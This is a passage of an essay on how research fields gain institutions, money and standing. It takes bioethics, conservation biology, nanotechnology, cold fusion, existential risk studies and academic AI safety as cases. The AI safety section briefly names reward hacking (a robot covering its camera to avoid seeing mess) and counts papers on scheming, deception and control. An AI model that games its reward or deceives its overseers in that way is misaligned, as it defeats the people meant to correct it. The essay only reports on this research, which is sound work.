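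Much of the money went to centres, doctoral students, research and training for doctors, nurses and social workers. The foundation and its grantees also persuaded licensing agencies to put questions about older patients in medical exams, which gave schools a reason to teach geriatrics whether or not they had a grant.

Muehlhauser has little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the Hartford Foundation, though some of its grants had disappointing results. He relied heavily on the foundation's own account, which may be too generous. Despite the grants, geriatricians are still scarce in the United States, partly because most other specialities pay better.

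Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, easily attracted ambitious people. Douglas Baird, who became dean of the University of Chicago Law School, joked that he got tenure for telling bankruptcy lawyers that "a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow". Scholars could take almost any branch of law and find something new to say about it.

Henry Manne, the field's main organiser, ran seminars lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and later ran others for judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. He also arranged fellowships for economics students who wanted law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows went on to academic posts. From 1985 to 1989, the Olin Foundation and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million, much of it for programmes at leading law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had such programmes,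 other schools wanted them too. Steven Teles, whose history of the movement is Muehlhauser's main source, says the seminars attracted people because they were intellectually exciting, and the professional networks that later proved useful were a by-product.

### Conservation biology, a field that began with an alarm

The founders of conservation biology wanted to prevent mass extinction, so their field is closer to one that studies catastrophes than bioethics or geriatrics is. Its main organiser was the biologist Michael Soulé. In the Society for Conservation Biology's *The Soul(é) of Conservation*, a colleague remembers Soulé phoning to invite him to a meeting about conservation. When the colleague asked what that was, Soulé replied, "Well, whatever it is, you are doing it!" Ecologists and geneticists could join the new field without retraining.

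*What Is Conservation Biology?* (Soulé, 1985) described the field as a "crisis discipline", in which people have to act before they know all the facts. An official planning a nature reserve can't wait for a complete theory of extinction, just as a surgeon can't wait for physiologists to finish their research. Soulé also stated the field's values openly, including that a diversity of organisms is good and that living things have value apart from their usefulness to people.

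Biologists founded the Society for Conservation Biology in 1985. In 1987 it launched a journal, *Conservation Biology*, and more than 200 people attended its first annual meeting, in Montana. Universities responded with new courses and graduate programmes. By 2006 the society had more than 12,000 members from over 140 countries, and at least 24 journals now deal mainly with conservation.

These dates make the field seem to have formed faster than it did. Soulé and Bruce Wilcox had already described the discipline in a book in 1980, and foresters and wildlife managers had worked on conservation for much longer. In *A Mission-Driven Discipline*, Meine, Soulé and Noss (2006) call the discipline both a continuation and a "radical reconfiguration" of the older relationship between science and conservation. Some of its quick growth probably came from people who already had jobs in conservation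 and now had a better name for their work.

Critics may object that advocacy could compromise the science. If a biologist who wants to save a species also estimates its risk of extinction, they may suspect her of exaggerating. Erica Fleishman, who became editor of *Conservation Biology* in 2009, thought that scientists should advise policymakers. But she was concerned that a few papers spelled out the policies their authors wanted, and she routinely asked authors to cut those lines, according to The Chronicle Review. In 2012 the governing board of the Society for Conservation Biology declined to renew her contract because of this practice. Akst reports in *To Advocate or Not?* that several board members resigned in protest.

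Defenders reply that medicine has a mission too. Soulé compared conservation biology with cancer biology, and people don't generally think worse of cancer researchers for wanting patients to live. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a science must have no goals, but it is less convincing on bias, since medical researchers use control groups and blinded trials because they know they want their drugs to work. Fleishman's cuts wouldn't have solved that problem either, because removing a sentence about policy doesn't correct a biased estimate.

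The field's leaders still argue about its purpose. Kareiva and Marvier (2012), in *What is Conservation Science?*, kept Soulé's idea of a crisis discipline but wanted it to rest more on evidence and to serve people as well as wildlife. The Society for Conservation Biology still campaigns, and its *SCB Policy Statements* include a 2020 letter on managing the Mexican wolf and a 2021 statement on the attack on the US Capitol. Critics could fairly question whether ecologists have expertise on the second subject. Still, the dispute over Fleishman came 27 years after the society's founding, when the field had students, journals and employers. It might have done more harm in the first five years.

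### Molecular nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler also started with a promise and a warning. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined microscopic machines, or "assemblers", that would put atoms together one by one and "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", including more assemblers. Drexler feared that machines which copied themselves without limit might consume the living world, a scenario that became famous as "grey goo".

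Muehlhauser thinks that advocates of molecular nanotechnology hurt themselves by courting the public before they had done much technical work. That is slightly unfair to Drexler, who published a short scientific paper on molecular engineering in 1981. But his detailed technical book, *Nanosystems*, appeared only in 1992, six years after his popular book. By then many chemists resented an idea that had no experiments behind it and got more attention than their own research. Some also believed, wrongly, that it was getting a lot of money. Advocates made things worse by writing dismissively about the chemists, the people best placed to help them.

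The argument became public in December 2003, when *Chemical and Engineering News* printed an exchange between Drexler and Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry. Smalley had argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms, because they would be made of atoms themselves, and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already build proteins precisely without any. Smalley answered that the cell's machinery works in water and can't make materials such as steel. Drexler thought machines could hold reactive molecules in the right positions without water. Neither had an experiment that could settle the dispute. Smalley also accused Drexler of frightening people with stories about self-copying machines.

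Two days after the exchange appeared, President Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology. Most of the money went to chemistry and materials science, as it had since the government's nanotechnology programme began a few years earlier, and none was specifically for Drexler's assemblers. The word "nanotechnology" had helped attract the money, but by then it mostly referred to work other than Drexler's.

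Research on the more ordinary dangers of nanomaterials did become established. Toxicologists could expose cells and animals to tiny particles and measure the damage, and regulators needed the results. In 2005 the National Science Foundation funded centres at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, to study nanotechnology's effects on society. Centres for studying its environmental effects followed in 2008. The journals *Nanotoxicology* and *NanoEthics* both began in 2007. They mostly published work on particles, privacy and regulation, and grey goo got little serious research.

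Something similar had happened with chemical mutagens, when a cheap test drew researchers towards cancer and away from inherited mutations. But toxicologists had good reasons to leave grey goo out and study particles. Nobody knew how to build an assembler, and in 2004 Drexler himself co-wrote a paper arguing that molecular factories wouldn't need machines that could escape and copy themselves.

### Cryonics

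Cryonics companies preserve people at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. They began doing this in the 1960s but had preserved only about 250 people when Muehlhauser wrote.

Cryobiologists, the biologists who freeze cells and tissues for ordinary purposes, rejected cryonics. They called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. They also changed the rules of a professional society to keep cryonicists from joining, and threatened to boycott the only company that supplied suitable storage vessels. Mike Darwin, the main source for these events, is a cryonicist and may be biased. But if he is roughly right, cryobiologists made it harder for anyone with the relevant skills to work on cryonics.

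As with nanotechnology, the advocates sought publicity early and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. Muehlhauser suspects that this slowed both fields but is very unsure how much. The main claims of both may simply be too doubtful to support a larger field.

### Price's argument about reputation

The philosopher Huw Price worries that science may dismiss a real danger in the same way. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), he recalls telling the astronomer Martin Rees in 2012 that some of the subjects they wanted a new Cambridge centre to study had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered. They hoped to use Cambridge's good name to make such subjects respectable enough for scientists to find out which ones deserved attention.

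Price describes a "reputation trap" in which scientists avoid a disreputable subject because they don't want to look like cranks, so little good evidence appears and the subject stays disreputable. In most of science this only delays a discovery. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, for example, faced ridicule for saying that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and later won a Nobel Prize. But a delay of decades could be disastrous if the neglected idea concerned a catastrophe. Price borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison to emergency rooms, which examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing one who is would be much worse.

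A simple calculation shows how low the bar could be. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *q* the chance that research would confirm it if it were, *L* the value of finding out, and *C* the cost of the research. The research is worth funding if

*pqL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/(*qL*).

With *C* at $10 million, *q* at 0.1 and *L* at $1 trillion, the claim needs a probability of only 1 in 10,000.

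His main example is cold fusion, which two chemists claimed to have achieved in 1989. It is a possible benefit, not a danger, but he thinks missing it could also do great harm because the world needs clean energy. There is decent evidence of a stigma. Carl Gotzmer, the chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory, said that others who had tried such research considered it "a career ender". In 2004 the Department of Energy asked 18 experts to review the field, and about a third found the evidence for nuclear reactions at least somewhat convincing. The panel almost unanimously supported funding well-designed proposals, but researchers complain that the money never came. In 2021 the department's agency for high-risk research described the result as a stalemate, in which researchers needed convincing evidence to get funding but couldn't produce it unless they were funded first.

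Price's critics mostly accept the principle but deny that cold fusion is likely enough to work for it to apply. *New Scientist* wrote in 2016 that there was "no compelling reason to think cold fusion will work" and that private investors could take the risk. Price answers that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. He asks only whether the probability that cold fusion works exceeds about 5%.

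The number of fringe claims is a harder problem, and Price admits that far more of them have failed than succeeded. Anyone can make *L* enormous by describing a large enough benefit or disaster. If a thousand claims passed the test at $10 million each, investigating them would cost $10 billion. Funders then have to compare tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well. Choosing among claims by reputation is unfair, but it takes little effort and is right most of the time.

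Price's record also shows how hard it is to stay open-minded without becoming credulous. He bet several critics that at least one of two inventors would produce fairly convincing evidence of a working device within three years. In March 2019 he thought one of them, Robert Godes, probably had. Three physicists judged the bets a few months later and ruled against him, though they were more willing to agree that the field deserved attention. By 2022 he was at least 80% confident in the claims of a Japanese company.

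Wrongly accepting a warning can also do more harm than wrongly funding an energy experiment. A failed search for cold fusion wastes some money, whereas a false alarm about a biological technique could lead governments to ban useful medicine. Scientists can still study the danger, but the low bar for research should be kept separate from the bar for restrictions. Price's proposals are mostly compatible with this, since he wants scientists to tolerate unpopular questions and to stop using words such as "crank" in place of arguments.

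### Money, stigma or nothing to work on?

The table compares the cases on the three most likely explanations. Several entries are rough judgements.

| Field | Early or dedicated money | Hostility from neighbouring experts | Work that newcomers could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | $10–20 million | Strong | Plenty | Established |
| Geriatrics | $451 million from one foundation by 2012 | Little | Plenty | Established, but short of doctors |
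| Law and economics | At least $4.45 million in 1985–1989 | Some | Plenty | Established |
| Conservation biology | Many sources | Some, over advocacy | Plenty | Established |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Mostly private donors | Strong | Mostly theory | Marginal |
| Cryonics | Mostly private donors | Strong | Freezing, but no test of revival | Marginal |
| Cold fusion | Private investors, and later Google and the EU | Strong | No reliable experiment | Marginal |

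Lack of money doesn't explain the failures well. Donors sustained nanotechnology and cryonics for decades, and Snodin and Kinniment found that molecular nanotechnology had funders who tolerated risk for years. More money might have helped, but the field of law and economics gained a place in leading law schools with modest grants.

Hostility fits the pattern better, except in bioethics. Stigma probably does the most damage when the hostile experts control the jobs. Bioethicists could ignore angry surgeons because judges, politicians and hospitals wanted bioethical advice. Drexler's supporters couldn't ignore chemists, because chemists would have reviewed their grant proposals and chemistry departments would have had to hire their students.

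A lack of tractable work is an explanation consistent with all seven cases. In each of the marginal fields, researchers had no experiment that would reliably show progress. This is hard to separate from stigma, because scientists look down on fields without results and also avoid fields that others look down on. One comparison helps a little. Ned Seeman's DNA nanotechnology shared some of Drexler's ambition to build precise structures out of molecules, but Seeman could make small structures and show them to other chemists, and his field slowly grew.

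The other comparison is cold fusion. From about 2015, Google spent $10 million on experiments at several respected institutions, which gave the researchers money and protection from ridicule. In 2019 they reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of the effects supporters claimed. They couldn't create all the conditions supporters think are necessary, so the result isn't final. But if stigma had been the only thing holding the field back, a rich and respected sponsor should have made more difference. The project did change attitudes, though. The European Union later awarded two grants worth nearly €10 million in total, and at least one Navy group took up the subject because of the paper.

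The best explanation is probably that the lack of workable experiments came first and stigma then made it harder to fix. Even when founders can't find an experiment, they can avoid insulting the people most likely to think of one.

### What dependence on one funder costs

A young field may need a patient backer. FreakTakes, a newsletter about the history of research, gives the example of Warren Weaver, who took charge of the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. For about two decades he spent roughly 80% of its budget on what he named molecular biology, although many key experiments failed in the first five years. By 1965 molecular biologists had won 18 Nobel Prizes, and 15 of the winners had received Rockefeller money. But a foundation that funds much of a field will naturally have funded most of its winners, and we don't hear much about foundations that made an equally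 large bet on a field that failed.

A field that relies on one funder may lose it, as the nuclear field lost Ford and MacArthur. Bioethics lost several funders at about the same time. Callahan recalled that the large foundations that had supported the Hastings Center stopped giving regular grants for bioethics after the 1980s, to his centre or anyone else. In a list of grants from 1995 to 1998, only about 5% of the 1,000 largest American foundations had given anything for bioethics, and one had a programme for it. The field survived because medical schools had to teach the subject and hospitals needed ethics committees or something similar to keep their accreditation.

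Funders can also steer a field towards their own interests. In the 1970s, conservatives set up regional law firms, supported by local businessmen, to defend free markets in court. The businessmen tended to lose interest in free markets when government intervention favoured their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised this arrangement in a report for the Scaife Foundation, and several foundations moved their money to national groups with clearer principles. A small group of funders could correct a mistake quickly, but people whose salaries depended on them could lose their funding just as quickly.

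Weaver planned to stop funding molecular biology once other funders could take over, and he then moved on to crop research. Molecular biologists could expect government support because their results mattered to medicine. A field that studies an unlikely catastrophe has fewer obvious funders to replace its first donor, unless some agency, company or university comes to need its results.

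## How far has the general study of global catastrophic risk become a field?

Existential risk studies has research centres, a shared vocabulary and a fast-growing literature, but no journal for the whole field and apparently few permanent posts. It depends heavily on private donors. Its first university centre, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024, but not for lack of money, since a large part of its biggest grant was unspent.

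### From a list of dangers to an institute

In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie surveyed the main threats to human survival and defended the "doomsday argument", a disputed probabilistic argument which suggests that humanity has less time left than most people assume. In 2002 Bostrom called such threats "existential risks".

Bostrom founded the Oxford institute in 2005 as a three-year project funded by the donor James Martin. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the institute, Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, finds it surprising that it ever started, because academic funders like subjects with prestige, a track record and a home discipline, and this one had none of these. For the first few years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They had to take grants where they could find them, so the institute's first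 major project, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of human enhancement.

In 2008 Bostrom and Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays, and the institute held a conference on the subject. The book's definition of a global catastrophic risk is still the most widely cited, though Jehn and colleagues say it is perhaps also the vaguest. But the book gave researchers studying very different dangers a common phrase, which hardly anyone else used.

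Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) began as one chapter of a planned book on existential risk. After it was published, the Future of Humanity Institute received larger sums. James Martin's school at Oxford had given the institute £2.5 million by 2014, and Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. At its peak, just before the Covid-19 pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, scholarships for Oxford doctoral students and a two-year programme for young researchers.

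### Why did the Oxford institute close?

The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, although by then most of its researchers were not philosophers. Sandberg says appointing a senior person from another discipline was nearly impossible. He also reports that after the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, staff had to read and write 308 emails to get it paid into the institute's account. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

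Bostrom called this "death by bureaucracy". A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures" for its research and had done so before deciding to close the institute. In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. Neither statement gives a specific reason, so nearly all the detail comes from people who lost their institute. Sandberg blames the faculty only in part. He admits that the institute neglected university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and kept an informal structure after growing too large for one.

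Cherwell also mentions two scandals. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for racist remarks in a 1996 email. A few months earlier, Sam Bankman-Fried had been implicated in a huge fraud case. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement with close ties to the institute. Neither scandal can explain the freeze, because it began in 2020. They may have made the faculty less willing to lift it, though neither side has said so.

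The institute hired people for two or three years and extended the contracts of perhaps 30% of them, which probably made it easier to close. Sandberg thinks this policy let the institute take chances on unusual candidates. It also meant that a hiring freeze would leave the institute without staff within a few years. Its AI governance group left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions and did well as an independent organisation, which suggests that the work could still attract money and staff elsewhere.

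### The other centres

Sandberg says the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge opened in 2012. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by Sundaram and Mani, who both work at the centre, gives the year as 2011. Huw Price, one of the centre's founders, made his argument about scientific reputation partly as a case for it. Its first executive director had been an administrator at the Oxford institute.

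Several independent organisations opened at about the same time, including the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Another, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), studies how people could eat after a catastrophe. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a newer think tank, studies the risks from a Latin American perspective. In 2025, Sundaram and Mani knew of no institution in Asia or Africa explicitly devoted to the subject.

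Teaching is harder to trace. Stanford and the University of Chicago have offered undergraduate courses on human extinction and similar catastrophes, and Stanford and Cambridge have hosted conferences. But a course that only one professor teaches may end when that professor leaves, and Oxford's scholarships show that training can depend on a single centre staying open.

### What the literature looks like

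The 2025 review by Jehn and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to measure the field. The team built a network from the 3,437 documents its search found, using bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite many of the same works. A shared reference counts for less if many documents cite it, so that a few famous books don't make everything look alike. A work that only two documents cite adds 1/2 to the strength of the link between them, while one that 200 documents cite adds 1/200.

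Roughly half of the documents had too little in common with the rest to be included in the network, and the team checked these by hand for important work. Software sorted the others into clusters, and the team dropped the irrelevant ones, leaving ten clusters with 1,105 documents. They cover the field's foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and biotechnology.

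The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, doubling roughly every three and a third years. The number of papers on arXiv doubled only about every six years, so the general growth of science probably doesn't explain most of the increase. But the field's measured size depends heavily on the catalogue searched. In Scopus, a commercial database, Sundaram and Mani found only 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". Jehn's search found more partly because it included the full text of documents where OpenAlex had it, and so picked up passing mentions.

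Authors in the United States and Britain wrote about 60% of the publications. A few people wrote a large share of the work on foundations and on food security. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and David Denkenberger of ALLFED have published the most. No journal serves the whole field. *Futures* comes closest, but its papers are mainly in the foundations cluster, while the AI researchers prefer *AI & Society*.

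About a quarter of each year's publications are on AI. Neither nuclear war nor asteroids has a cluster, although Jehn and colleagues cite a study of the United Nations' digital library in which nuclear war accounted for 69% of the mentions of existential hazards. Both topics had specialists long before anyone spoke of existential risk.

A search for two phrases also misses some of the field's own research, since a technical paper may never mention the larger worry behind it. Jehn himself led a study of seaweed as food after a nuclear war, and it contains neither phrase. Some researchers, especially in technical AI safety, post their work on online forums, which academic catalogues don't cover. The review is therefore a better guide to who has adopted the vocabulary than to how much anyone knows about the risks.

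### How many markers has the field reached?

Bostrom's 2002 paper is the most natural starting point for the study of global catastrophic risks as a class, though it contains more classification and argument than calculations others could check.

| Marker of uptake | Event | Years after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| First published technical warning | Bostrom's paper on existential risks (2002) | 0 |
| First dedicated grant or programme | Martin's funding for the Oxford institute (2005) | 3 |
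| First lasting institution | The Cambridge centre (2011 or 2012) | 9 or 10 |
| Regular teaching and posts | Some courses and fellowships | Partly reached |
| Self-sustaining field | Heavy reliance on a few donors | Probably not reached |

The 3-year lag is a low estimate, because the institute spent much of its early effort on human enhancement. If 2008 is a fairer date for the first real programme on catastrophes, the lag is 6 years. The Oxford institute ran for 19 years, which is long for a research centre, so it could also count as the first lasting institution if the marker didn't exclude institutions that have closed.

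Jehn and colleagues conclude that the field is "firmly established". They are right that it has a growing literature on many subjects. But they work in the field themselves, and a field can produce 150 documents a year while most of its authors hold jobs in other disciplines or depend on short grants. If universities regularly advertised permanent posts in the field, it would be easier to believe that it could survive losing its main donors.

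Governments have begun to want some of this research. A 2022 US law led the RAND Corporation to produce a national assessment of global catastrophic risks, and the United Nations' Pact for the Future, drafted in 2024, mentions existential risks. But a report to Congress every ten years still creates much less demand for research than the IPCC's continuous work does in climate science.

It is also unclear whether the field should become a separate discipline. Jehn and colleagues want more conferences and perhaps a journal, but they acknowledge that the field may be too small for a journal or may do better publishing in those of other fields. The research on food is a good argument for keeping some general centres. A volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could both block sunlight and ruin harvests. A way to grow food in the dark would help after either, but volcanologists and arms controllers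 are unlikely to develop one.

### Criticism from inside the field

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp, at the Cambridge centre, criticised their field's founding ideas in *Democratising Risk*. They argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even do harm.

They mainly criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that it would be good for people to become something more than human. Total utilitarianism holds that we should seek the largest possible sum of well-being, so creating happy people counts as a gain. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations we should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

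The combination matters because of a simple calculation. If extinction would prevent *N* future lives, then lowering its probability by Δ*p* saves

Δ*p* × *N*

lives on average. One low estimate puts *N* at 10<sup>16</sup>, even if people never leave the Earth. Reducing the risk by one in a billion would then be worth 10 million lives, and could take priority over saving millions of people today. Anyone who doubts that preventing a birth is as bad as a death will reject this result, however carefully someone has estimated the risk.

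Cremer and Kemp also object, in *Democratising Risk* (2024 reprint), that Bostrom's definition covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Under it, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. A defender can answer that putting two outcomes in one category doesn't make them equally bad. Even so, most people would be surprised to find such a society on a list of disasters, and a policymaker who reads only the headline risk estimate won't know that the estimate includes it.

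Their remedy is to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of whether extinction is bad, and to give the public more say in which risks are worth taking. Researchers could separate the two fairly easily, because people who disagree completely about the far future can still work together to estimate the chance that a tenth of humanity will die.

Work within the field offers a reply to the attack on longtermism. Baum has argued that most measures against global catastrophes are worthwhile even for someone who cares only about the near future. If he is right, the field could drop the astronomical numbers and keep most of its practical advice. The literature has also broadened. Papers on foundations and governance dominated until about 2010, but later work is spread more evenly across the clusters. Cremer and Kemp accept that the field has become more diverse, but point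 out that far fewer people cite the alternatives than cite Bostrom.

Other insiders have criticised the field's methods. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*, found that researchers often used poor versions of a method when better ones existed. Sundaram and her co-authors, in *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), wrote that the field needed to decide what kind of community and science it should be. The philosopher Adrian Currie has defended a more exploratory style, arguing that cautious methods work only when scientists know roughly what the solution looks like. That is a good reason to tolerate rough early estimates, but not to ignore better ones when they are available.

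The field's membership is also narrow. About 75% of the authors in the 2025 review are men, judging by first names, and so are all ten of the most prolific. Sandberg partly blames the university for the problem at Oxford, saying that its insistence on conventional academic careers sometimes kept the institute from hiring people from under-represented groups. He may be right about Oxford, but university hiring rules can't fully explain the pattern across the field, because several of the most prolific authors work at independent organisations that set their own.

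Cremer and Kemp also worry that the field relies on millionaires and billionaires, some of whom advise the centres they fund. In Sandberg's experience, ordinary academic grants pushed researchers towards less important questions, while unrestricted money from a sympathetic donor let them choose their own. Both views can be right, since a donor who shares a centre's outlook has little reason to interfere with it or to fund a rival outlook. Open Philanthropy funded the 2025 review, which Kemp and Sundaram co-wrote and which repeats several of their complaints. But the two were established researchers by then, and a newcomer with the same complaints might find it harder to get a grant.

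## How fast has academic computer science taken up AI safety?

Academic computer scientists largely did little work on AI safety for half a century. Some began to get grants for it in 2015, and many more have taken it up since 2023. At three leading machine-learning conferences, safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Most of the recent papers have no visible tie to the organisations and donors that built the field. Courses, permanent posts and journals seem to be appearing more slowly, though they are harder to count.

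### Fifty-five years to the first grants

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people might be unable to stop a fast machine once they had started it, so they had better be sure its purpose was the one they really wanted. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer machines, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Both arguments were clear enough, but computer scientists could test almost nothing in them, and no computer of the time came close to posing the danger.

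The first organised work on AI safety took place outside universities. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was funded by donations and published much of its research online. Staff at the Oxford institute later took an interest too, but most of them were not computer scientists. An academic who followed only the main AI conferences could easily have missed this work.

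In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico for leading AI researchers and people worried about advanced AI. Elon Musk then donated $10 million, and that summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. University computer scientists could now apply for money to study AI safety under that name.

The next year brought a list of problems to work on. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, turned the philosophers' worries into a technical agenda, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes. It set out five problems:

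1. Negative side effects: a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it to care about vases.
2. Reward hacking: the robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it covers its camera.
3. Scalable oversight: people can't check everything the robot does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
4. Safe exploration: the robot should try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
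5. Distributional shift: a robot trained in offices may behave dangerously in a factory.

A graduate student could study any of these with a small simulation. Also in 2016, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Frickel and Gross would expect such a founder to help a movement, since few people in the discipline could dismiss him as an outsider.

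### Public statements and new centres

AI safety was still a small part of computer science when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the statement's signatories, along with hundreds of researchers. Two of the researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

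Universities have since opened or expanded several centres that define the work quite differently. Carnegie Mellon has one for conceptual research, which tries to anticipate problems that today's systems don't yet show. Coefficient Giving funds it, according to the centre's site, CoRe Safe AI. The University of Maryland leads TRAILS, a four-university institute for trustworthy AI that has a $20 million award from two US government agencies. In August 2026 TRAILS gave out just over $515,000 in seed grants for subjects including safer autonomous drones, how people express trust in AI, and help for local governments with AI policy (Ventsias (2026), in *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*). Little of this resembles Wiener's worry, so public money for "trustworthy" AI doesn't necessarily go towards preventing catastrophes.

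The field also has a society, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which holds an annual conference for academics, companies, non-profits and governments. But the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project connected with Georgetown University, notes that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the leading research repositories.

| Marker of uptake | Event | Years after 1960 | Years after 2016 |
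|---|---|---|---|
| First published technical warning | Wiener's article (1960), or "Concrete Problems" (2016) | 0 | 0 |
| First dedicated grant or programme | Future of Life Institute grants (2015) | 55 | 1 year earlier |
| First lasting institution | Berkeley's centre (2016) | 56 | 0 |
| Regular teaching and posts | Some centres, courses and fellowships | Partly reached | Partly reached |
| Self-sustaining field | Many papers without dedicated funders, but some centres rely on donors | Unclear | Unclear |

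Neither starting date is satisfactory. Wiener's argument included no calculations that others could check. "Concrete Problems" came after the first grants, so at least one funder must already have found the earlier arguments convincing enough to fund research.

### How many papers are about safety?

The most detailed count covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and NeurIPS. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: safety; reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general work on AI's abilities.

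| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The three conferences have similar shares, so NeurIPS probably won't change the percentage much, but it will add several hundred papers to the total.

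The early percentages are less reliable than the later ones. Suppose that a fraction *p* of papers are really about safety, that the model recognises a fraction *s* of those, and that it wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of the rest. The measured share is then

*m* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* matters. If the model identified every safety paper but also wrongly counted one in 500 of the others as safety papers, about five of the nine papers from 2019 would be mistakes, compared with about 22 of the 999 from 2026. The true share would then have grown about 60-fold, rather than the 25-fold in the table. So the size of the increase is uncertain, but a constant error rate couldn't have produced an increase.

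Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, was the largest topic over the whole period, with 657 papers. Alignment training, which tries to make models follow people's intentions, was second with 457. Adversarial robustness, which deals with inputs designed to fool a model, had 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, had 286. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it.

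Only about 4% of the safety papers cover topics closer to the catastrophic scenarios. Of these, 55 are on testing for dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, 9 on control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to) and 3 on biological risks.

The count also included a full-text search for known safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a tie to at least one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with an available text (16%) did. Nine papers are too few for the 2019 percentage to mean much, but most of the growth was in papers without a tie. Those rose from 4 to 804, while papers with a tie rose from 5 to 150. By a separate estimate, the number of people working full-time on technical safety, mostly at dedicated organisations, only doubled, from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025.

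Some of the 804 may have ties that the search missed, because it used a fixed list of organisations and covered only the first page and the start of the acknowledgements. The people who ran it think it missed about 10% of affiliations, which is too few to change the overall result. Open Philanthropy is the philanthropic funder credited most often, in 120 papers. The next is credited in 10.

The count of conference papers leaves out a good deal of safety research that appears as preprints, company reports and blog posts, or at workshops. It measures how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning. It also includes papers whether or not they would help prevent a catastrophe, so a narrow study of how to trick a chatbot into swearing could count as much as a method for detecting deception.

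### Why other counts give different answers

*Whose Safety?* covered 69,290 papers from a broader set of ten conferences, three of them on ethics. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. These figures are close to those from the narrower count of three conferences, but they only weakly confirm them, because both counts used language models from DeepSeek with similar definitions and included many of the same papers.

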